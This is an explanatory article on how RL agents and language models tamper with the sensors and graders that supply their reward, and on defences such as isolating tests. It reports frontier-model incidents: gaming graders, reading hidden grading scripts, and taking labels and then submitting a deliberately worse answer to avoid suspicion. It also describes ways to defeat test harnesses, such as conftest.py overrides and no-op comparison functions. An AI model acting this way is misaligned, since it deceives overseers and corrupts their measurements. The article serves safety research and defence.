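# Preventing agents from manipulating a sensor that supplies their training signal

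## How an agent can control the sensor that trains it

Sensor tampering occurs when an AI agent falsifies the measurements used to compute its training signal. For example, an agent scored through a camera might place a picture of the finished job in front of the lens. Its score would rise even though the job wasn't done, and training would reinforce the tampering because it depends only on the score.

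Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, usually a neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Because nobody specifies which actions to take, agents have discovered Go strategies that no human had thought of, but they also discover ways of collecting reward that their designers didn't want.

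### From the world to the policy update

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, gives a toy example in *Environmental goals*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. The designers want an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a video camera. A human observer presses a button when they see an apricot on the plate, and each press gives the agent a reward. As long as the observer presses the button exactly when a real apricot is there, learning to produce button presses is the same as learning to serve apricots.

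The training signal passes through several steps before it changes the policy. It starts with the state of the world, which here is whether the plate holds an apricot. A sensor turns part of that state into a report. "Sensor" here means anything whose report feeds the training signal, such as a camera, a microphone, a suite of software tests or, in this case, a person. An evaluator, which may be a hand-written formula or a learned model, then turns the report into a reward of 1 for a press and 0 for no press. The training algorithm uses that reward to update the policy.

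Yudkowsky lists four ways to get the reward without the apricot, and they fall at different points along this path:

- The agent makes cheap fake apricots that fool the observer, so the sensor reports a success that never happened.
- The agent takes control of the button, which also produces a false report, by cruder means.
- The agent changes the relation between the button and what it receives, which amounts to rewriting the evaluator.
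- The agent takes over the reward channel and puts in whatever number it likes, and the observer and the button cease to matter.

Easier sources of reward may not be available to the agent at first. In a toy version of the problem, Yudkowsky restricts the agent's actions during an early phase, so that real apricots are the only source of reward. Later the agent can take more actions, and some of them offer easier sources. An agent can therefore look well trained while it is too weak to get reward any other way.

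Real systems have more parts that an agent can interfere with. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger, Everitt et al., 2018) lists the observation the evaluator uses, the code that implements the evaluator, and the machine register that holds the reward. If the evaluator is a network trained on human feedback, the agent can also interfere with that feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) mentions an agent that prevents the user from giving feedback or manipulates them into giving the wrong kind.

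In 2018, Leike and colleagues could offer only a rather contrived example, a bug in Super Mario World that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. In theory, an agent could use it to write its own score. Coding agents have since made the problem common, because their tests are often in the same folders as their work. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on agents that disabled assertions (checks that halt a program when something is wrong), leaked labels or falsified intermediate metrics. The paper itself is about agents that rewrite the software around them from one round to the next. If such an agent tampers with a component, the change lasts beyond the episode because later versions inherit it.

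Two quantities run through everything that follows. The *intended reward* is the reward the agent would get if the designers could see what really happened. The *observed reward* is the reward the agent actually receives, computed from sensor reports. Write s for the state of the world, O for the process that produces the sensor's report, R for the reward function in use, and R* for the one the designers would write if they could see everything and state exactly what they wanted. Then

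observed reward = R(O(s))  
intended reward = R*(s)

Training pushes up the observed reward. The intended reward rises with it only as far as the two move together.

### Gaming the reward, changing it, and feeding it false information

The reward function R can differ from the intended goal because it was badly written from the start. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that was supposed to win the race scored more points by circling in a small area and repeatedly hitting the same targets, crashing into other boats as it went. It did not alter the scoring. Researchers call this reward gaming or specification gaming, and DeepMind (2020) attributed it to how the task was specified rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

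An agent can also change its reward function. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter built a small grid in which movable words determine what earns reward. The user wants diamonds, but the grid holds more rocks than diamonds, so the agent earns the most by pushing the reward word so that rocks earn reward, then collecting rocks. A standard reinforcement learner quickly found that tampering earned it more reward.

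The agent can also falsify O(s), the information R uses, without changing R. Everitt and Hutter imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, and the car stops driving.

*Reward tampering* means improperly influencing the process that produces the observed reward, whether by changing the reward function, corrupting the feedback that trains it, or falsifying its input. *Sensor tampering* falsifies the input without changing the reward function; Everitt and Hutter call it "RF-input tampering". Leike and colleagues point out that a more accurate reward model can in principle fix reward gaming, whereas tampering may require stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback.

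Improper influence on a sensor is hard to define. An agent that turns its head changes what its camera shows, which is acceptable. Taping a picture over the lens is improper, even though the camera still works normally and shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and Hutter therefore define tampering as any change that takes the relation between the sensor's output and the task-relevant features of the world outside its intended range. The designers have to specify that range, since the mathematical definition doesn't include it.

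Some cases are hard to classify as either gaming or tampering. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. Most people would call this gaming if the robot just brushes a badly placed switch, but tampering if it wedges the switch down. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that sensor tampering is a special kind of gaming in which false input makes the reward function give the wrong reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a review of such cases, similarly finds that the boundary between flawed rewards and loopholes in the environment is fuzzy.

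### Wireheading and the delusion box

An older word for much of this is "wireheading". Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), traces it to 1950s experiments in which rats neglected eating in order to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. Usage varies, and *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies the word to any manipulation of the measurement process, treating it as a subset of reward hacking, which covers both gaming and tampering. In that sense wireheading is close to reward tampering, and the term doesn't specify which link the agent attacked.

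*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this control with a "self-delusion function", d. A principal observes the world and issues an inner reward, such as a chess judge's −1 for a lost game, and the agent receives d(inner reward). The function d depends on the state of the world, and hence on what the agent has done. When the sensor works as intended, d leaves the inner reward unchanged. If the agent has rigged the sensor to show 1 at all times, d turns every inner reward into 1, so the agent receives the reward for a win even when it loses.

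Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* had already presented a more general form of the idea in 2011 with the "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent modify its inputs before they reach it. Each action combines an ordinary action in the world with a small program that the box runs on the resulting observation. For a reinforcement learner, the reward is one component of the observation, so the agent can program the box to replace that component with 1, the maximum. Everitt and Hutter classify the delusion box as falsified input. That fits most of its uses, but Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner overwrites the reward itself.

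Whether such an agent will use the box depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let p be that probability, and let r̄ be the reward it expects from honest work in a world that has a box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying the box is worth at least p × 1, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, which generously grants a perfect score in every world without a box. The first exceeds the second when

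p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work yields half the maximum reward, the agent switches by the time p passes two thirds. If honest work yields 0.9 of the maximum, the threshold is about 0.91. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because exploration can bring p as close to 1 as needed.

Ring and Orseau applied the same argument to three other designs. An agent that pursues a goal defined over its observations also uses the box, as does one that tries to predict its next input, because it can feed itself inputs that are easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because the box gives it no new information about the world. All four are idealised planners, and the reinforcement learner is modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. The argument can therefore establish which behaviour an objective favours,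 but not what a particular neural network will learn.

### A gridworld with fake observations

In a small example from Everitt and Hutter, an agent moves around a grid that contains a diamond, a rock and a goal area, and it can push objects. The designers want diamonds in the goal area. The agent sees only the four tiles up and to the right of it, and the reward function's input is limited to the same four. The observed reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the most recent view of the goal area.

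The grid also has a tile that corrupts the view. Each visit to it places a fake diamond over one of the four visible tiles. Another tile does the same with fake rocks. The fakes follow the agent wherever it goes, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The view holds at most four fakes, and adding a fifth removes them all.

On the honest route, the agent takes one step up, pushes the diamond right into the goal area, and stops. The reward function correctly counts one diamond per step. On the tampering route, the agent visits the corrupting tile until fake diamonds fill its view, then walks to the goal area. If all four visible tiles lie inside that area, the reward function counts four diamonds per step, even though the real diamond hasn't moved.

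To total the reward over a 100-step episode, suppose the agent needs 2 moves before the honest route starts to yield reward and 13 before the tampering route does. These move counts are only for illustration.

| Route | Steps that pay | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98 | 98 × 1 = 98 | 98 × 1 = 98 |
| Tampering | 87 | 87 × 4 = 348 | 87 × 0 = 0 |

A standard reward maximiser ranks policies by total observed reward, so it ranks the tampering route, at 348, above the route without tampering, at 98. The intended reward plays no part in the ranking. With these move counts, tampering wins in any episode of 17 steps or more, and in a shorter one the detour takes too many steps. Once the agent stands in the goal area with four fakes in view, having the real diamond there as well would add nothing to its observed reward.

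An agent has an *incentive to tamper* when tampering raises the quantity that training maximises. Everitt and Hutter identify such incentives using a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the gridworld, one path runs from the agent's action through the position of the diamond to the reward. Another runs from the action through the state of the lens, then the observation, to the reward. A standard agent will use whichever path yields more reward, and fixes that change the objective try to remove the second path.

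The agent sees through the same camera as the reward function, so covering the lens also blinds the agent, which deters it a little. In an earlier version of the example, Everitt and Hutter note that the agent would do well to memorise the way to the goal area first. If the reward function has its own camera, as an outside monitor would, the agent can falsify that camera's view without blinding itself. Once the agent has found this trick, it is unlikely to give it up. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about any easy way to high reward.

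### A diamond behind a camera

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, designed an example in which nobody can see the cheating, unlike in the gridworld, where anyone who looks at the whole map can. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. The actuators are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI runs them, and the owners see the room only through a camera.

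The AI plans using a learned model that takes the camera's recent footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show afterwards. People judge some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video the second model scores highest. People can follow simple plans from start to finish, but they have only the video to judge complicated ones.

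A plan can keep the diamond on its pedestal, let a thief take it while the camera shows an old picture of it, or swap it for a fake. All three plans lead to the same video, so they get the same score. The search can arrive at a tampering plan without any practice at deception if it covers enough action sequences and finds one in which tampering is easier than stopping the thief.

More cameras, perhaps watching one another, or a person sent in to look could provide additional checks. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are worth having but don't want to rely on them, because even more sensors may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated planner. They also consider it dangerous and unstable for a system to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own guard. They see more hope in the predictor. To forecast correctly that a disabled camera will keep showing a diamond,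 the predictor must in some form represent the fact that the camera no longer shows the room. ARC proposes training the model to answer questions about that fact, but the model may instead learn to give the answer a human would reach from watching the video.

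## When trained agents tamper with their reward

An agent that receives its reward through a sensor can explain that reward in two ways. In the apricot example, the reward might depend on whether a real apricot is on the plate, or only on whether the observer's button is pressed. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent would notice this ambiguity and act on it.

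### Testing the sensor

Their agent is an idealised planner in an unfamiliar world, and it has to learn its goal from what it observes. Let A be the hypothesis that apricots produce reward and B the hypothesis that button presses do. By Bayes' rule,

P(B | data) / P(A | data) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(data | B) / P(data | A)]

Whenever the agent honestly serves an apricot, A and B predict the same reward, so the last factor is 1 and the agent's odds stay the same, even after a thousand apricots. To learn more, the agent has to do something for which A and B predict different rewards, such as pressing the button itself while the plate is empty. The designers meant A, but the reward actually comes from the button, so the agent gets the reward and A's prediction is wrong.

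Cohen and colleagues describe this as confusion between a message and what it refers to. The designers send a large reward as a message that something in the world is satisfactory. But the agent can always suppose that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that.

An agent can risk little by trying the button compared with what it might gain. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent gives B a probability of 10%, and 1,000 steps remain. By trying the button, the agent gives up at most one step's honest reward, 0.5. If B is true, it can collect 1 instead of 0.5 on each of the remaining 999 steps, so the expected gain is about 0.1 × 0.5 × 999, or 50. An agent that reasons this way tries the button and then has a reason to keep control of it.

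The argument applies only to an agent that thinks of B, gives it more than a negligible probability and understands the value of an experiment. The agent must also be able to survive the experiment. If the designers would notice the first press and shut the agent down, the expected value of experimenting changes. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises a more drastic conclusion from Cohen and his colleagues, that under two assumptions a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. The experiments below cannot test that conclusion.

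### When tampering is the best available action

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* contains a short lemma that leaves out the agent's uncertainty altogether. It concerns an agent that already knows how its actions affect the sensor. Observed rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps in the future counts γᵏ times as much as a reward now, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The lemma makes three assumptions:

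- A tampering action yields an expected observed reward of 1, whatever state the world is in.
- Honest actions, which affect the sensor only by changing the world, yield an expected reward of at most r_task, which is less than 1.
- The tampering action is available in every state.

An agent that tampers at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better. An agent that acts honestly once and then does whatever is best collects at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). Subtracting the second total from the first gives

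1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r_task = 1 − r_task

Tampering is therefore better than honest work by at least 1 − r_task, where r_task is the most reward an honest step can earn and is less than 1. If r_task is 0.9, the agent gives up at least 0.1 in reward by taking one honest step, however far ahead it plans.

The lemma's conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions. The gridworld with fake diamonds violates the third assumption because the agent must first walk to the corrupting tile, and in a short episode the walk isn't worth it. The first assumption fails if tampering carries a penalty or yields extra reward only once. The lemma also describes only the optimal policy, and training often produces a different one.

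### Does training on reward produce an agent that seeks reward?

Alex Turner raised this objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Cohen and colleagues' planner and the lemma's optimal agent both choose actions because of the reward those actions bring. A trained policy may not work like that. Consider REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms for training a policy on reward. After the agent takes action a in state s and receives reward r, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ by

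Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is a step size, b is a running average of recent rewards, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking the action. A reward above the average makes the action more likely next time. The update rule uses the reward as a number but doesn't require the policy to represent it. If an agent has served only apricots, every above-average reward has reinforced serving apricots, and no update has reinforced pressing the button, even if pressing it would yield a higher reward.

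The objection limits how tampering can begin, but it gives much less reason to expect that tampering will stop once it has happened. If the agent tampers once by accident and the reward is high, the same formula makes tampering more likely, whether or not the policy has any notion of reward. A robot arm that Paul Christiano and colleagues trained from human feedback in 2017 is probably an example. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and an object, so that the object looked grasped. Trial and error is enough to explain this, without assuming that the arm had a model of its raters.

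Whether large language models also learn to aim at the reward is an empirical question. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can earn high reward without representing it. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about the grader. To measure this, they change those beliefs and check whether the model's behaviour changes in response.

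The researchers train two copies of a model, each on a different set of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The researchers then give both copies the same task without stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users, reasoning that graders would reward it for doing so.

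Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the model's belief about the grader had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

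The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding evaluations in which the grader and another party differed over style, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents instead set two other parties against each other, with no grader involved, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little, which suggests that the trend wasn't only due to later versions absorbing synthetic documents more readily. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in a copy trained to cheat on tests.

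Turner's objection is therefore logically sound, but it doesn't describe the late o3 versions well, because their behaviour depended heavily on what they believed the grader would reward. The experiment shows that these models had the kind of motive Turner thought training needn't produce. It doesn't show that they would falsify a measurement if they could, since breaking a promise isn't sensor tampering.

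The effect may not occur in other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers. The effect did not appear.

Variety in the training tasks may be one reason for such differences. Højmark and colleagues point out that tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. If a model splits a fixed amount of training across 100 environments, a habit that works in only one of them gets about 1% of the practice, whereas working out what the grader wants can be rewarded in all 100. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant after training, even if it was very rare before. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this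 takes, and the boundary between where it becomes dominant and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that expresses the pressures on a trait as measurable quantities. It too predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. If this is right, Turner's objection is strongest for an agent trained on one narrow task and weakest for language models trained on very large collections of graded tasks.

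### Language models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* follows its lemma with an experiment whose design nearly guarantees that the lemma's assumptions hold. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer a question and then grade their own answer between 0 and 1. The tasks are judging whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. Each training run uses REINFORCE for 500 rounds.

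In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model grades its own answer, and that grade is its reward. In the "Honest" condition, the model still grades its answer, but the reward comes from an external measure. For summaries, that measure is ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. In a control condition, the model gives no grade and the reward comes from the external measure.

In the Selfgrade condition, where the model could set its own reward, Llama learned to give high grades on summaries. Its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

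Only part of the inflation came from the reward. On summaries, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition. The gap was already about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where a high grade earned no reward, so the link to the reward accounts for roughly the remaining 0.37. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the Selfgrade gap was only about 0.20. A model could also inflate its grades and still do the task. Mistral gave itself high grades in arithmetic and got 75% of the answers right.

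This is sensor tampering, since the model supplies a false report. It is about as easy as tampering can be, because the designers gave the model control of the sensor and asked it for a reading after every answer. The experiment shows that these models tamper when the opportunity is always available, but it is little evidence of whether they would look for a hidden one.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tried a less direct version with Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model. The model rated each of its answers from 0 to 9, and training used the rating as the answer's reward. The rating itself earned reward only for being a valid number. Training therefore favored any change in the answers that drew a higher rating. Zhong trained the same starting model 60 times, with very different results. Some models claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words,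 and one stated in its answer that the draft deserved full marks. That last model was persuading its own rater, which is closer to exploiting an easily fooled evaluator than to falsifying a measurement. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test which design choices mattered.

### A button that satisfies the agent's needs

In the self-grading experiments, tampering is the best policy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) built a case where tampering is nearly worthless, and the agents still failed.

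The main task, DoorKey-8x8, is a small gridworld. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, and reaching the goal earns up to 1, with more for arriving sooner. To help it learn, Metoyer added a second reward modelled on biological needs. The agent has three needs, for seeing new views, grasping objects and opening doors. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, and the matching event reduces it. The total drive is

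D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and the extra reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. If D rises, the reward is negative.

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and the final drive can't be negative, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from needs. Metoyer then gave the agent a button that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it on the first step earns the whole 0.75. Later presses only recover the reward the agent has lost as its needs grew. For example, if each need grows by 1/160 per step and nothing relieves it, the drive is about 0.012 ten steps after the first press. The agent has lost that much reward, and a second press returns it.

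The lemma's first assumption fails here, because the button doesn't give the maximum reward every time. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that pressing the button once or twice and then solving the task earned at least 1.46 on every one, so the best policy tampers a little and reaches the goal.

Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps each. With the button, 2 of 80 runs learned to solve the task. Without it, 71 of 80 did. The runs covered two growth rates, each with and without a common rescaling of the learning signal:

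| Growth per step | Rescaling | Solved without button | Solved with button | Steps spent pressing, with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18.9% |

In a second gridworld, KeyCorridorS3R1, the figures were 0 of 20 with the button and 20 of 20 without.

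The last column of the table gives reason to doubt that the agents became addicted to the button. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14.3% of steps, and at the slower growth rate the agents pressed it less often than that. Their choices were close to random overall. They usually collected the key (73–92% of episodes) but rarely opened the door (14–17%). Metoyer therefore prefers the more cautious description that PPO fails to learn the task and the rate of pressing adjusts to how fast the needs grow.

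A plausible explanation is that the button removes the guidance the extra reward was supposed to give. When the grasping need is already near zero, picking up the key barely reduces it, so it earns almost no extra reward. This explanation is incomplete, because the agents with a button also did worse than agents with no extra reward. In DoorKey with rescaling on, 11 of 20 runs solved the task with the goal reward alone, compared with 1 of 20 with the extra reward and the button.

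Penalizing the agent for each press restored learning. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs solved the task, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. Before the runs, Metoyer predicted that 0.1 would not be enough. In a simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing at a penalty of about 0.011, so the penalty that worked for PPO may be well above what would deter an ideal agent. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1.

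Pressing the button is a clear case of sensor tampering, since it changes only the need levels that the reward function reads. The agents failed at the task when they had the button, even though pressing it added little reward, because the learning algorithm never found the better policy. Cohen and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which a planner tampers because it has worked out that tampering will increase its reward.

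A designer might hope that a better reward would keep agents from exploiting the button. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) uses a reward chosen by automated search rather than designed by hand. Each candidate reward has four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. The search varied twelve numbers that set how much each need matters, how far an event relieves it, and how fast it returns. One of the two search methods, CMA-ES, concentrates new candidates around earlier successes. The reward CMA-ES selected helped agents learn the two tasks used in the search and a third that was not.

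Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey-8x8 with this reward and a free reset button, which had not existed during the search. The average success rate over the entire training run fell from 0.829 without the button to 0.136 with it, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents with no extra reward scored 0.286 in a separate set of runs. Before the search, Metoyer had published a prediction that learning would collapse if pressing the button at the start of an episode earned a positive reward. The selected reward met that condition, so the prediction of collapse was fixed before any agent trained with the button.

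The evidence that these agents came to prefer the button is weak. Metoyer had decided in advance to call behaviour "wireheading-like" if learning fell clearly below that of agents with no extra reward and the agents pressed the button more than once per episode. Near the end of training they pressed it about 46 to 48 times in a typical episode, but failing episodes are long, so presses took up only 7.9% of steps, again below the 14.3% expected from random choice. An agent pressing at random would have passed the same test. The collapse in learning is well supported, but it doesn't by itself show that the agents preferred the button.

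Metoyer advises including foreseeable exploits in the environments used to select a reward, because a weakness that never appeared during the search could not be penalised.

### Language models in the AI safety gridworlds

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small tests for reinforcement learning agents. Several of the tests record both the reward the agent observes and a hidden reward that corresponds to the intended one. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao converted the tests to text and gave them to language models.

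Only one of the tests, Tomato Watering, is about sensor tampering. The agent should water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. Four models played it without any training on the task:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 4.00 |
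| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |

The gaps are consistent with three of the models using the bucket, but they are weak evidence of a strategy. The prompts gave the models the grid and the list of actions but left out the task's purpose and how it awarded reward, so a model might step onto the bucket without knowing what it does. Even GPT-5-mini collected only a quarter of the highest possible observed reward, which is about 55.

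The scores can be misleading. In another of the tests, Safe Interruptibility, which checks that an agent doesn't resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a nearly perfect hidden score. But its reasoning showed that it had walked into the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning, but not on the tomato task. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters in four environments, two of which separate the observed reward from the hidden one. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps but earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50. In Absent Supervisor,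 taking a shortcut reduces the observed reward only when a supervisor is watching. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of 25.

Before training, the same models scored poorly on both measures and showed no such gap, so the training produced the gap. Neither exploit is tampering, because the arrows and the supervisor work as designed.

The failures resemble Metoyer's in that the models found a rewarding shortcut almost at once and tried the intended behaviour too rarely for training to reinforce it. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their own history, and adding a bonus for randomness. The exploration prompt delayed the shortcut, but none of the changes prevented it. A small randomness bonus had no useful effect, and a larger one made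 the models' output incoherent.

As Turner points out, training can only strengthen what the agent does, so an agent that never tampers won't learn to tamper. For the same reason, an agent that starts by taking a shortcut won't discover how to do the task as intended.

### Frontier models

Purpose-built tests do not establish what the largest models do in ordinary training and evaluation. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* that some models had edited the code that scored them. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) and its 2025 study of hacks learned in production training examine similar behaviour under controlled conditions.

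Editing the code that converts test results into a score is reward tampering but usually not sensor tampering, because the test results may still be accurate. An agent that disables an assertion so that a broken program passes has tampered with the sensor, since the test results themselves are now false. The two are easy to confuse in software because the tests and the scoring function may sit in the same file, and one edit can change both.

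Højmark and colleagues collect more recent examples. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a deliberately worsened solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Stealing the labels is a different kind of exploit from sensor tampering, because it left the scoring system intact. Submitting the worsened solution is closer to tampering, because it was meant to mislead anyone who looked at the score. Early training versions of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their output to suit.

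Some cases from the late o3 versions are more blatant. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but attached data revealed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model satisfied the grader instead of the user. In another, a model found a hidden grading script that checked the code for a pattern irrelevant to the task, and it inserted that pattern. Højmark and colleagues say they chose these transcripts because they are striking. Both models gamed the grader, but no sensor gave a false reading.

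Højmark and colleagues report evaluations aimed specifically at reward-seeking, in which two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So at least 7% of the transcripts must contain such an action without any stated reasoning about a grader, and a monitor that reads only the model's reasoning could miss it. These situations were chosen to provoke attention to the grader, so the figures don't estimate how often a deployed model falsifies a sensor. Çağatan and Zhao note that most recent cases of reward hacking came to light through targeted testing after a model had been built. Such testing can show that a behaviour exists, but not how often it occurs in normal use.

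## Keeping the measuring equipment out of the agent's reach

The most direct way to prevent sensor tampering is to put the sensor where the agent can't alter it. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, that would mean removing the tile that corrupts the view. For a coding agent, it means protecting the tests. Locking their folder isn't enough, because a grader usually has to run the agent's code to find out whether it works, and code that runs alongside the tests can change their results.

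### Separating the agent's work from the grading

Simple precautions can prevent many exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 language models took improper shortcuts in multi-step computer tasks. In the ordinary version, the grading script was stored alongside the agent's files, as it is in many public benchmarks. The hardened version restricted the agent's access to files, protected the grading files and checked that the agent had carried out each step. Exploits, which included reading leaked answers as well as tampering, fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

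A stronger sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach) wouldn't have the same effect by itself. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, point out that most attacks on graders use access the benchmark itself provides, so the agent doesn't need to escape the sandbox. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, an agent can add a file called conftest.py to its work. The testing program loads that file automatically, and code in it can overwrite every test result. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for reinforcement learning, mentions an agent that bypassed its tests with such a file. The service now leaves test-configuration files out of the work it grades, restores the official tests and normally runs them in a fresh environment.

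Moving the tests to a separate sandbox helps most against an attacker who doesn't know what they check. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 5 to pass 102 programming tasks without solving them. They next copied only the agent's output into a separate sandbox and graded it there. Then a weaker model repeatedly attacked the grader and fixed the weaknesses it found.

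| Grader | Attacks that succeeded | The same, when the attacker could read the grader's code |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Separate sandbox, after repairs | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Separation alone hardly slowed an attacker that could read the grader's code. In one task, the tests had been moved but the agent's code still ran alongside them. The submitted code replaced the function that compares results with one that does nothing, so every comparison passed.

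Houlamy and colleagues therefore separate running the tests from judging the results. One of their tasks asks the agent to extend a small scripting language so that the expression "abcdef"[::2] returns "ace". The test environment receives the expression without the answer, runs the agent's code and sends back the output. A trusted program elsewhere holds the answer and compares it with the output. Even if the agent's code takes over the whole test environment, it can't pass by reporting that the tests succeeded, because it still has to return "ace". The system does accept the reported outcome for tests of existing features that the task doesn't ask the agent to change.

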